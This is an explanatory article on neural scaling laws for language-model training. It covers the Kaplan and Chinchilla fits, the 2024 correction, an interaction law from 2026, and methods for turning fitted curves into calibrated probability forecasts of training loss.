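# Forecasting New Scaling Laws in AI Training and Scoring the Forecasts

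## Scaling laws and the kinds of forecast made about them

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's performance to something its developers can increase, most often model size, the amount of training data, or the computation used in training. To find one, researchers train models at different scales, measure each one's performance, and fit a curve to the results. The curve is useful because very large training runs are expensive. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once. They therefore have to choose its size and training length beforehand, based on a prediction.

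### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its cross-entropy loss, or simply loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text that it did not train on. Loss is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. A loss of 2.3 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual next tokens was about one in ten. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that assigned equal probability to every token in it would have a loss of about 10.8.

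The inputs to a scaling law are written as N, D and C. N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Papers count N differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, because the trend looked cleaner without them, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses separate symbols for the two counts. The choice changes the fitted exponents, so forecasters have to specify which count they are using.

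For a dense transformer, the standard architecture in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the three quantities obey a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. A backward pass then computes how the loss would change if the parameters changed. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the operation count for a single matrix of parameters. The backward pass needs one matrix product to find the gradient for the parameters and another, equally large, to find the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the earlier layers need. These add 4N operations, for a total of 6N per token and 6ND for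 the whole run. *Backward-forward FLOP ratio*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also finds that the backward pass typically takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. The first layer is an exception, with a ratio of one to one, because no earlier layer needs the gradient for its inputs.

The approximation is close to a full count. For six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. Regulators appear to use the approximation too. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion training tokens and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which equals 6ND to the precision given.

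The rule underestimates compute for long contexts because it leaves out the step in which transformers compare each token with the others in its context. The compute for that step grows with the length of the context. How To Scale Your Model calculates that it equals all the rest once the context is eight times as long as the model is wide, or about 64,000 tokens for a model of width 8,000. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, N must count only the parameters active for each token. If a run repeats data, D must count every pass.

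N and D together determine C, so only two of the three can be chosen independently. A law stated in terms of C alone therefore depends on how the compute budget is split between model size and data. Usually the split is assumed to be compute-optimal, meaning that no other split of the same budget would give a lower loss.

### A power law with a floor

Most scaling laws for loss are variants of one formula:

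L(x) = E + k·x^(−a)

Here x is N, D or C, with the other inputs large enough not to limit the model, and E, k and a are fitted constants. The second term is a power law with exponent a. Multiplying x by ten shrinks this term by the same factor whatever the starting value of x, while E stays constant. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) called E the irreducible loss and the second term the reducible loss.

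Loss should have a floor because a writer could have continued most sentences in more than one way. Even an ideal model would have a loss equal to this remaining unpredictability, the entropy of the text. Henighan and colleagues therefore interpret E as an estimate of the entropy, and the reducible loss as an estimate of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). They state the assumption behind this interpretation, which is that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy, even with results from the largest models of the day. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69 and interpreted it as the entropy of natural text. It seems safer to treat that figure as a parameter of one fit, for one body of text and one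 tokenizer, than as a measured property of language.

The exponents are small, so a large reduction in the reducible loss takes a much larger increase in x. If a is 0.3, ten times as much x halves the reducible loss. If a is 0.1, the same increase leaves 79 per cent of it, and if a is 0.05, it leaves 89 per cent. Halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times as much x when a is 0.1 and about a million times as much when a is 0.05. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.05 for compute. Their formula has no E, so the 89 per cent applies to the whole loss.

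The floor also changes how the curve looks on a graph. Suppose E is 1.7, a is 0.1, and the smallest run has a reducible loss of 1.

| x, relative to the smallest run | Reducible loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.49 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 1.95 |

Subtracting E from both sides of the formula and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log k − a·log x. This is a straight line with slope −a, so the reducible loss is straight on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The loss itself still includes E, so its curve flattens as it nears that floor. A straight line through the first two losses in the table gives an exponent of 0.034, about a third of the true one. At a millionfold scale, the same line gives a loss of 1.68, which is below the floor and therefore impossible under the formula that generated the numbers.

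This mistake happens with real data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) report in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the irreducible loss, E, can easily make an exponent look less than half its size. Including E is still difficult because nobody observes it directly. If the fitted value is too low, the line that should be straight flattens at large scales, and if it is too high, the line bends sharply downward.

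### Inside and outside the fitted range

Interpolation predicts the loss of a run that lies between runs already in the data, while extrapolation predicts the loss of a run beyond them. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls extrapolation to unseen amounts of compute or data the primary practical use of a scaling law. Researchers usually check a scaling law with a held-out test, in which they fit the formula to some of the runs and measure its error on the others. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) includes held-out points in every plot of its fitted curves. A held-out test can cover only scales at which someone has already trained a model.

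Extrapolation is harder than interpolation partly because very different curves can fit the same data and then diverge beyond it. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) proposes reporting the range of predictions from all the fits that do nearly as well as the best one, not just the best fit's prediction. The true relation may also bend. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, traced the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, and fitted straight lines separately to the first, middle and last thirds of those points. The three lines gave different predictions, a sign of curvature that the team noted and left for later work.

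"Law" is a strong word for these formulas. Kaplan and colleagues compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to individual molecules. But physicists can derive the gas law from the behaviour of the molecules, so they know when it will fail. Kaplan and colleagues had no such theory, and said that without one it was hard to determine when their laws could be trusted.

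Researchers are still looking for a theory of scaling laws. One popular idea is that the power law in the loss comes from power laws in the data, such as the one for word frequencies. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) takes this approach, starting from the hypothesis that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power law in the number of preceding tokens. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict random walks on a random graph that contained no power laws. The loss still followed a power law in both N and D, with a far smaller squared error than the best exponential curve. Power laws in the data therefore seem unnecessary for a scaling law, but this result doesn't explain what determines the exponents for real text. When the same researchers replaced language with simpler and simpler imitations of it, the exponent for model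 size changed steadily while the exponent for data hardly changed.

Without an explanation for its exponents, a scaling law is an empirical regularity that holds under the conditions of the runs used to fit it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, describes it as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers typically study these laws with the architecture and training data held constant, and that the formula and its coefficients may depend on the architecture and the range of sizes. If a developer changes the architecture between the small runs and the large one, the result also reflects that change and may not test the law at all.

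### Three kinds of forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance of each possible outcome, either as a single figure (a 70 per cent chance that an exponent will exceed a given value) or as a predictive distribution over all the values a loss could take. It needs resolution criteria so that readers can agree on what happened. It also needs a score from a proper scoring rule, because a single outcome cannot show whether 70 per cent was a good figure.

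The most common forecast concerns the value a known law will give at a new scale. An example question is: "A laboratory has fitted a law to runs of up to 10^22 FLOP. Will its next run, at 10^24 FLOP with the same architecture and data, end with a loss within 0.02 nats of the fitted curve?" The forecaster has the curve, the scatter of the runs around it, and perhaps a record of earlier extrapolations. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between runs that differ only in their random starting point at roughly 0.02, so in a similar set-up the answer for a much narrower band would depend mostly on luck. Barkeshli and colleagues define the loss in a scaling law as the lowest achievable with any choice of learning rate, batch size and similar settings. A badly tuned run can therefore land above the curve even if the law is correct, so the question should include a rule for such runs.

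Other forecasts concern a revision of a known law's parameters or form. The fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as the Chinchilla law after the model they trained, has an exponent of 0.28 for data. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *If the experiment in the Chinchilla paper is repeated*, was whether a repeat "by a credible actor before 2026" would find an exponent greater than 0.32. A stored copy of the page shows a 66 per cent chance. The threshold is exact, but the quoted wording does not settle whether a new fit to old runs counts as a repeat. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), for example, reconstructed part of the original data and disputed the published confidence intervals. Two forecasters with identical views about data and exponents could give different probabilities because they interpreted "repeat" differently.

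A revision can also replace the formula itself. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest replacing the Chinchilla formula for the joint effect of N and D with a small neural network that learns the loss surface from the runs, because the network fits better. A forecaster who expects only the constants to change would miss this kind of revision.

The remaining forecasts are about whether someone will find a scaling law for a new quantity. Henighan and colleagues, for instance, have already looked beyond the loss and found a regular relation between model size and the amount of information that a model extracts about an image from its caption. A forecaster might now be asked, "Before 2029, will a published paper give a formula for how success on a fixed set of tasks depends on the number of AI agents working together, and will that formula predict, within a margin stated in advance, the result for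 a group ten times larger than any used in the fit?" The forecaster has no agreed curve to extend and no residuals to measure, and so must rely on weaker evidence, such as how often researchers have found laws of this sort and how many people are looking for one. The question requires a prediction at ten times the scale because some formula can be fitted to almost any smooth set of points after the fact.

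## How loss depends on model size, data and compute

Regular curves like these predate large language models. Hestness and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* that error fell as a power law in the amount of training data, in translation and speech recognition as well as language modelling. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) fitted a single formula to model size and data together and used small runs to predict larger ones. The law that developers came to rely on for language models also dates from 2020. A second team found different exponents in 2022, a third corrected that team's constants in 2024, and a fourth proposed a different formula in August 2026. These revisions give forecasters the best-documented example of how a scaling law changes.

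### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found three power laws, each for the case in which the other inputs do not limit the model:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

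L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

In the last formula, C is in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each), and the formula applies when the developer splits the compute in the best way. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The first formula gives a loss of 2.30 for the largest models in the study, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and the tokenizer, and the team attached no fundamental meaning to them.

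None of the three formulas sets a minimum loss above zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trends at the upper end of the range they tested, but wrote that performance would have to flatten out before the loss reached zero.

They also combined the first two laws into one:

L(N,D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here N_c and D_c are the two large constants, and α_N and α_D are the exponents 0.076 and 0.095. The formula reduces to the law for model size when data is unlimited, because the second term in the bracket vanishes, and to the law for data when model size is unlimited. Because the outer exponent applies to the whole bracket, the benefit of more data depends on how large the model is. Hoffmann and colleagues dropped this feature two years later, and the 2026 proposal restores it.

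Developers acted on Kaplan and colleagues' advice about how to spend compute. They concluded from how the loss fell during training at different model sizes that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of data only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should then make the model 5.4 times as large, train it on 1.9 times as many tokens, and stop well before the loss levels off. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a commentary on the later dispute, attributes that choice directly to the 2020 curve.

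### Chinchilla and the compute-optimal split

Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer. Their models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways, which *Chinchilla Scaling* lists. One was to train models of fixed sizes for varying numbers of tokens and note which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix the compute budget and vary the model size. A model that is too small lacks capacity and a model that is too large sees too few tokens, so the losses at one budget form a valley. The team fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size. The remaining method was to fit one formula to all the runs at once:

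L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the loss due to the model's finite size, and the third is the loss due to the finite amount of data. Either term can shrink without changing the other.

The valley method has become the most popular of the three. *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits* (2026) lists DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek among the method's users. The method can misplace the valley's lowest point when α and β in the formula differ, because the two sides of the valley then rise at different rates, but a parabola is symmetrical.

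Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the division of compute between N and D as the core of the subject, and with the additive formula the best division takes only a few lines to derive. Since C ≈ 6ND, a fixed budget buys D = C/(6N) tokens. Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only free quantity:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger model lowers the second term and raises the third. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, and multiplying that condition by N gives

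αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) again and solving for N gives the optimal size, and dividing C/6 by that size gives the optimal number of tokens:

N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). So N* is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and a developer with four times the compute should double the model and double the data. If they are unequal, the input whose term shrinks more slowly should get more of the growth, and the best number of tokens per parameter drifts as a power of compute, with exponent (α−β)/(α+β). A fixed ratio is therefore a consequence of α and β being nearly equal, and a modest revision to either one can turn it into a rising or a falling ratio.

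All three methods gave an exponent close to one half for model size. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It did better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with a similar amount of compute. This tested the advice beyond the range of the original data, because Chinchilla was more than four times the size of any model used in the fit. But it tested the shift to a smaller model and more data more than it tested the exact ratio. Gopher had about one token per parameter, and models trained at many ratios between that and 20 would probably have beaten it too.

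Along the optimal path, both reducible terms fall with compute at the same rate, with exponent αβ/(α+β). The published constants give an exponent of about 0.15, three times the 0.050 in the 2020 formula. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post that rewrites the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute alone, gets 0.156 and 0.151 for the two terms, which differ only because of rounding. Most of the difference from 0.050 comes from the loss floor, which the 2020 formula leaves out. With the floor included, the slope of the Chinchilla curve is about 0.08 at 10^18 FLOP and 0.02 at Chinchilla's own compute budget.

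### Why the two answers differed

With a hundred times the compute, a model should be 29 times as large under the 2020 advice and 10 times as large under the 2022 advice. Researchers took two years to explain the difference, and the causes they found were ordinary.

One reason the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws differ is that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are a small share of a large model's parameters but most of a small model's. One model they trained had two layers and a width of 128. By their formula it has about 0.39 million parameters, but its embedding matrix, with one row for each of 50,257 tokens, adds another 6.4 million. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has 1.47 billion parameters, and its embedding matrix adds only 80 million. From the smaller model to the larger, the count without embeddings grows 3,750-fold, while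 the full count grows 228-fold. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study using Kaplan's counting method and scale, and got coefficients close to Kaplan's. They concluded that the counting method and scale together explain much of the discrepancy, and recommended that future studies count all parameters and all compute.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues trained models to investigate why the 2020 law differs from the Chinchilla law. They reproduced the 2020 law on two datasets and then corrected three causes of the difference: the omission of the last layer's compute, the length of the warmup, and optimizer settings that did not change with scale. With all three corrected, their results agreed closely with the Chinchilla law. The exponent they had to explain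 was 0.88, which they note was the 2020 figure before post-processing. The more familiar figure, 0.73, is the value after post-processing.

The warmup can change the fitted exponent. It is the opening phase of a run, in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) rises gradually from a low value. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps at about half a million tokens per step, or 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 79 million parameters would finish its compute-optimal run before the warmup ended. Short runs therefore did badly. Larger models get shorter runs on a given compute budget, so at small budgets the best model looked smaller than it was. This bias disappears at large budgets, where the warmup is a negligible part of any run. Because the estimates were too low only at small budgets, the fitted line of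 best model size against compute was too steep. Leaving the last layer out of the compute count has a similar effect, because it understates the compute that the smallest models use.

The most recent argument is also about the learning rate. In mid-2026 Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimising language models at OpenAI when the original study appeared, published a post called *Scaling Laws, Honestly*. He claimed that the first scaling law was wrong because of a bug. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a Chinese news report on the post, the bug was that every model was trained for the same length, about 130 billion tokens, with a learning rate that fell to zero by the end. As the learning rate approaches zero, a model stops improving, so the loss curve flattens and the model appears to have learned all it can. Almeida admits that he also missed the problem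 at the time. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* reports that he wants a corrective note on the original paper.

The factual part of this account agrees with the 2020 paper. Its methods section gives 250,000 steps of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 131 billion tokens, and a cosine schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero. It also says results at convergence were "largely independent of learning rate schedule". Since the paper describes all of this, "bug" here would have to mean a flaw in the experiment's design, not a mistake in the code.

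The causal part is weaker. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule in 2022, and Porian and colleagues tested the idea. Learning-rate decay lowered the loss substantially, but they recovered the Chinchilla exponent even with a constant rate. The gap between the two laws can therefore be explained without the schedule, though the schedule may still have done harm in the 2020 runs. Almeida's account, as Wallstreetcn relates it, doesn't address this result. The Wallstreetcn report's larger claims deserve even less weight. For example, it says that a French model acquires some grammatical abilities 50 to 100 times as efficiently as an English one, a claim that *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* traced to a reader's comment under Almeida's post.

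### The error in the Chinchilla fit

The 2022 study also had a mistake in the constants from its third method. Its first two methods supported about 20 tokens per parameter, but the third method's published constants, put into the formula for N*, imply that the best use of Chinchilla's compute would have been a model of 32 billion parameters trained on 3.0 trillion tokens, or more than 90 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling*, by Besiroglu and colleagues, notes that the published parametric model is inconsistent with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla, and that their own refit is consistent with it.

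The cause was an arithmetic mistake in fitting the formula. The Chinchilla team searched for the constants that minimised a Huber loss, which gives outliers less weight than squared error does. According to Wallstreetcn, they averaged this loss over the runs when they should have summed it, and the search ended too early. Programs of this kind typically stop once further steps reduce the loss by less than a fixed amount. Averaging over hundreds of runs makes every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the program stops while the constants are still some way from the best ones. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* reports that the team publicly acknowledged the mistake. It is an unusually clear example of a wider problem. *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, a survey of fitting techniques, notes that the equation, the training set-up and the optimisation method can each affect a study's conclusions.

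The two sets of constants are as follows.

| Fit | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Corrected (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

The correction barely changed the exponent for model size, but it raised the exponent for data by almost a third, past the 0.32 in the Manifold question. It also raised the floor. With the corrected constants, the optimal model size grows as C^0.51, and the best use of Chinchilla's compute is a model of 73 billion parameters trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly what DeepMind built.

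For Chinchilla itself, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, the original constants give

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937

and the corrected constants give

L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974

The term for model size is nearly the same in both fits. In the corrected fit, the data term is less than half as large and the floor is higher. If compute increases 100-fold and the ratio stays at 20 tokens per parameter, N and D each grow tenfold. The next table adds this case, Gopher, and the limit of unlimited compute.

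| Parameters and tokens | Original fit | Corrected fit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion, 300 billion (Gopher) | 1.993 | 2.000 | 0.01 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 1.937 | 1.974 | 0.04 |
| 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 | 0.13 |

The two fits agree on the loss for Gopher, whose 300 billion training tokens lie within the range of the data. They diverge as the number of tokens moves beyond that range, and the gap roughly doubles between Chinchilla and the run with 100 times its compute. For that larger run, the original fit gives a loss slightly below the corrected fit's floor, which is a loss the corrected fit cannot produce at any scale. The extra compute lowers the loss by 0.12 in the original fit but by only 0.09 in the corrected one. A forecaster who used the original constants could have predicted another run like Gopher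 well but would have been overconfident about its successors.

Rounding explains some of the gap between the two fits. Hoffmann and colleagues reported β to two decimal places, and changing β by 0.005 shifts the predicted loss for Chinchilla by more than 0.02, which is over half the gap.

The error affected the recommended model size far more than the predicted loss because, for a fixed amount of compute, loss changes little near the optimal size. With the original constants, going from Chinchilla's actual split between parameters and data to the supposed optimum of 32 billion parameters changes the loss by only 0.007, which is less than the random variation of about 0.02 between otherwise identical runs. Model size can vary by a factor of two while the loss stays within that variation, so a tiny error in the fitted surface can produce a large error in the recommended size. I expect forecasts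 of the optimal ratio of data to parameters to have much larger relative errors than forecasts of the loss from the same fit.

### A law in which size and data interact

These corrections did not change the additive form. Its errors matter most when N and D are far out of balance, and developers now deliberately train models this way. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. A smaller model costs less each time someone uses it, and *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* explains that with enough users this saving covers the cost of the extra training.

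Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, tested whether size and data really act independently. In an additive law, a given amount of extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. In mathematical terms, the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero everywhere, whatever the constants. The team estimated that derivative from a public grid of 404 training runs called Farseer, without assuming any scaling law, and found that it was non-zero across the grid and mostly negative. Extra data therefore helped larger models more. Their proposed law adds one parameter to represent this:

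L(N,D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla law. When k is below 1, a large shortage of data reduces the gain from a bigger model, and a model that is much too small reduces the gain from more data. The outer exponent comes from the 2020 formula, where Kaplan and colleagues tied it to the exponents inside the bracket, but here it varies independently. Busbridge and colleagues had already used this form in 2025 as one part of a law for distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but they did not study the interaction between model size and data in its own right.

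Videau and colleagues found values of k between 0.31 and 0.45 on Farseer and on SK-Grid, their own grid of 134 runs. They fitted both laws with the same procedure and compared the laws' average errors, as a percentage of the measured loss, on runs they had left out of the fit.

| Held-out runs | Farseer, additive | Farseer, Skaling | SK-Grid, additive | SK-Grid, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
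| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Well beyond both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

An error of 2 per cent on a loss of 2 is 0.04 nats, the same as the gap between the two Chinchilla fits at Chinchilla's scale. In the first three rows, the new law is about two to three times as accurate. The additive law has an R² above 0.99 in the interior of both grids, so its fit there would not have revealed the errors at the edges.

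The last row is the closest to a real forecast, but it rests on little evidence. The large improvement on SK-Grid comes from three runs. The Farseer result comes from seven, and the difference between the two laws there is smaller than the variation between repeated fits. On Farseer's code data and the original Chinchilla measurements, k is between 0.77 and 0.90 and the two laws are about equally accurate. An interaction seems likely to be real in some training set-ups, but its strength varies between them, so a forecaster has no good basis for assuming k = 0.4 in a new one.

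The new law's advantage looks larger when both laws are fitted only to low-compute runs. Videau and colleagues refitted them to two edges of each grid, where either the model or the amount of data was small. These runs used about a tenth of the compute in Farseer and a fifth in SK-Grid. On runs well beyond the fitted ranges of both model size and data, the additive law was wrong by 9.8 per cent on Farseer and 14.6 per cent on SK-Grid, compared with 1.5 and 1.2 per cent for the new law. A laboratory that can do only small runs before a large one is in much the same position.

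The new parameter makes the loss floor, E, harder to estimate. The fitted E drops from 0.45 under the additive law to 0.03 on Farseer, and from 1.75 to 1.14 on SK-Grid. The team does not take this to mean that the loss has almost no floor, because with k below 1 the reducible part falls more slowly at large scales, and over the range of the data a slowly falling term looks like a higher constant. For the same reason, the original and corrected Chinchilla fits could agree about Gopher even though their floors differ by 0.13. None of the runs is large enough to show which floor is right, so a forecast of where the loss will eventually stop falling depends heavily on the formula the forecaster picks.

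The compute-optimal split is also unsettled. Raising the bracket to a positive power does not move its minimum, so the formula for N* above still holds, but its fitted constants change. On Farseer, the new law predicts that the optimal number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, with an exponent of −0.11, while the additive law predicts that it rises slightly, with an exponent of 0.03. Estimates made directly from the runs give about −0.14, which supports the new law. On SK-Grid, however, the new law predicts that the ratio rises.

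How much this matters to a forecast depends on whether the next run keeps the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the earlier ones. Videau and colleagues held out the 112 Farseer runs that used the most compute, eight at each of 14 ratios, and predicted them from the runs that used less. Across all ratios, the average error was 2.34 per cent for the additive law and 0.60 per cent for the new one. They also fitted a simple power law in compute, with a floor, separately at each ratio. Between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, its error was 0.77 per cent, lower than that of either other law in the same range.

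## Turning a fitted curve into a probability forecast

A forecaster has to estimate how likely each possible loss is for a future run, whereas an average error of 0.77 per cent describes only completed runs. Many scaling studies report confidence intervals for their fitted constants, which are a start. But these intervals usually omit some sources of error in extrapolating to the target run, and the omissions matter more the further the target is from the fitted runs.

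### From runs to a predictive distribution

The forecaster first chooses a formula and fits it. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, used a typical method. They trained transformers to classify simulated jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 runs. They minimised a Huber loss on the difference between the logarithms of each run's predicted and measured losses. A Huber loss grows linearly rather than quadratically for large differences, here those above 0.001. Because the search can end at a poor solution, they started it from many points and kept the best result.

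To see how differently a fitted curve could have come out, researchers refit the formula many times to altered versions of the data, which is called bootstrapping. In the standard version, each new dataset is drawn at random from the original runs with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) does this 1,500 times. Barkeshli and colleagues instead kept every run, randomly flipped the signs of the residuals, added them back to the fitted curve, and refitted the formula, 4,000 times in all. Uslu and colleagues refitted the formula to 100 random subsets that each contained 80 per cent of the runs. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses 100 subsets of 90 per cent.

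The subset method gives intervals that are too narrow unless the researcher rescales them, because two subsets that each contain 90 per cent of the runs are nearly the same dataset. If the runs are independent and the fit is well behaved, the standard deviation of the refits around the full fit is only √((1−f)/f) times the true standard error, where f is the share of runs kept. This factor is one half when f is 80 per cent and one third when f is 90 per cent. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* treats its narrow intervals as a sign that the estimates are stable, but subsets that large would produce narrow intervals in most studies.

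Next, the forecaster puts each refitted set of constants into the formula at the target's N and D to get a list of predicted losses. Each set has to stay together because the constants compensate for one another. For example, a higher floor usually comes with a larger exponent. *M3* (2026), a study of a model for financial market data, reports very uncertain constants from 20 measured losses. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.26 to 0.51 for the model-size exponent and from 4.97 to 5.56 for the floor. Even so, a fit to models of up to 366 million parameters predicted the losses of held-out models with 1.27 billion parameters with an average error of at most 0.53 per cent.

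The last step is to add the noise of a single run. *Practical Scaling Laws* points out that the spread of the refits describes uncertainty about the curve, not the scatter of a new run around it. Even with enough runs to make the curve almost certain, the next run's loss would still vary. A simple remedy is to add a randomly chosen residual to each prediction on the list.

*Practical Scaling Laws* instead uses conformal prediction, which measures the errors on runs left out of the fit and makes the band wide enough to cover, say, 90 per cent of them. The method assumes that the new error comes from the same distribution as those errors, so the left-out runs have to lie in the direction of the extrapolation. Even then, the band will be too narrow if errors keep growing with distance, because those runs are closer to the fitted runs than the target is.

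These steps cover only part of the uncertainty in a forecast.

| Source of uncertainty | How a forecaster can estimate it |
|---|---|
| Noise in a single run | Repeat runs with different random seeds |
| Fitted constants | Refit the formula to resampled runs |
| Choice of runs | Refit to runs with other sizes, ratios or tuning |
| Choice of formula | Fit several formulas and compare them at the target |
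| Change of regime beyond the data | Judgement, or the record of similar curves |

Published intervals often cover only one row of the table, and some cover none. The 95 per cent intervals in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) show only how the average error depends on which held-out runs are in the test. The paper states that they leave out uncertainty from the training seeds and the fit.

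### Runs that cannot separate size from data

Resampling only reshuffles the runs that a team has, so if those runs all lack some piece of information, every refit lacks it too. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analysed a common example, in which a team trains every model with the same number of tokens per parameter, k. D is then equal to kN, and the Chinchilla formula becomes

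L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

If α and β are equal, the two reducible terms merge into (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α), and the runs determine the sum in the bracket but not A and B separately. For example, if both exponents are 0.35 and k is 20, the sum is about 1,101 when A is 400 and B is 2,000, and also when A is 800 and B is 859. These two laws give the same loss at every model size when k is 20, so more runs at 20 tokens per parameter can't distinguish them. But for a model with a billion parameters and 1,000 tokens per parameter, the first law gives a reducible loss of 0.41 and the second gives 0.62.

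Real exponents usually differ slightly, so a fit to the runs can in principle separate the two terms. Kricheli and colleagues measured how hard this is with a condition number, the variance of the worst-determined combination of A and B divided by the variance of the best-determined one. They proved that this number grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. The gap is 0.06 in the original Chinchilla fit and 0.018 in the corrected one, so the correction makes the condition number about 11 times larger for anyone who trains at a single ratio of tokens to parameters.

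Kricheli and colleagues also checked 24 published sets of runs against a threshold for good conditioning, and 13 failed. Most of those missed the threshold by less than a factor of four, which they say leaves the split between model size and data weakly determined but the fit still usable. The Chinchilla runs passed because their ratios range from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter.

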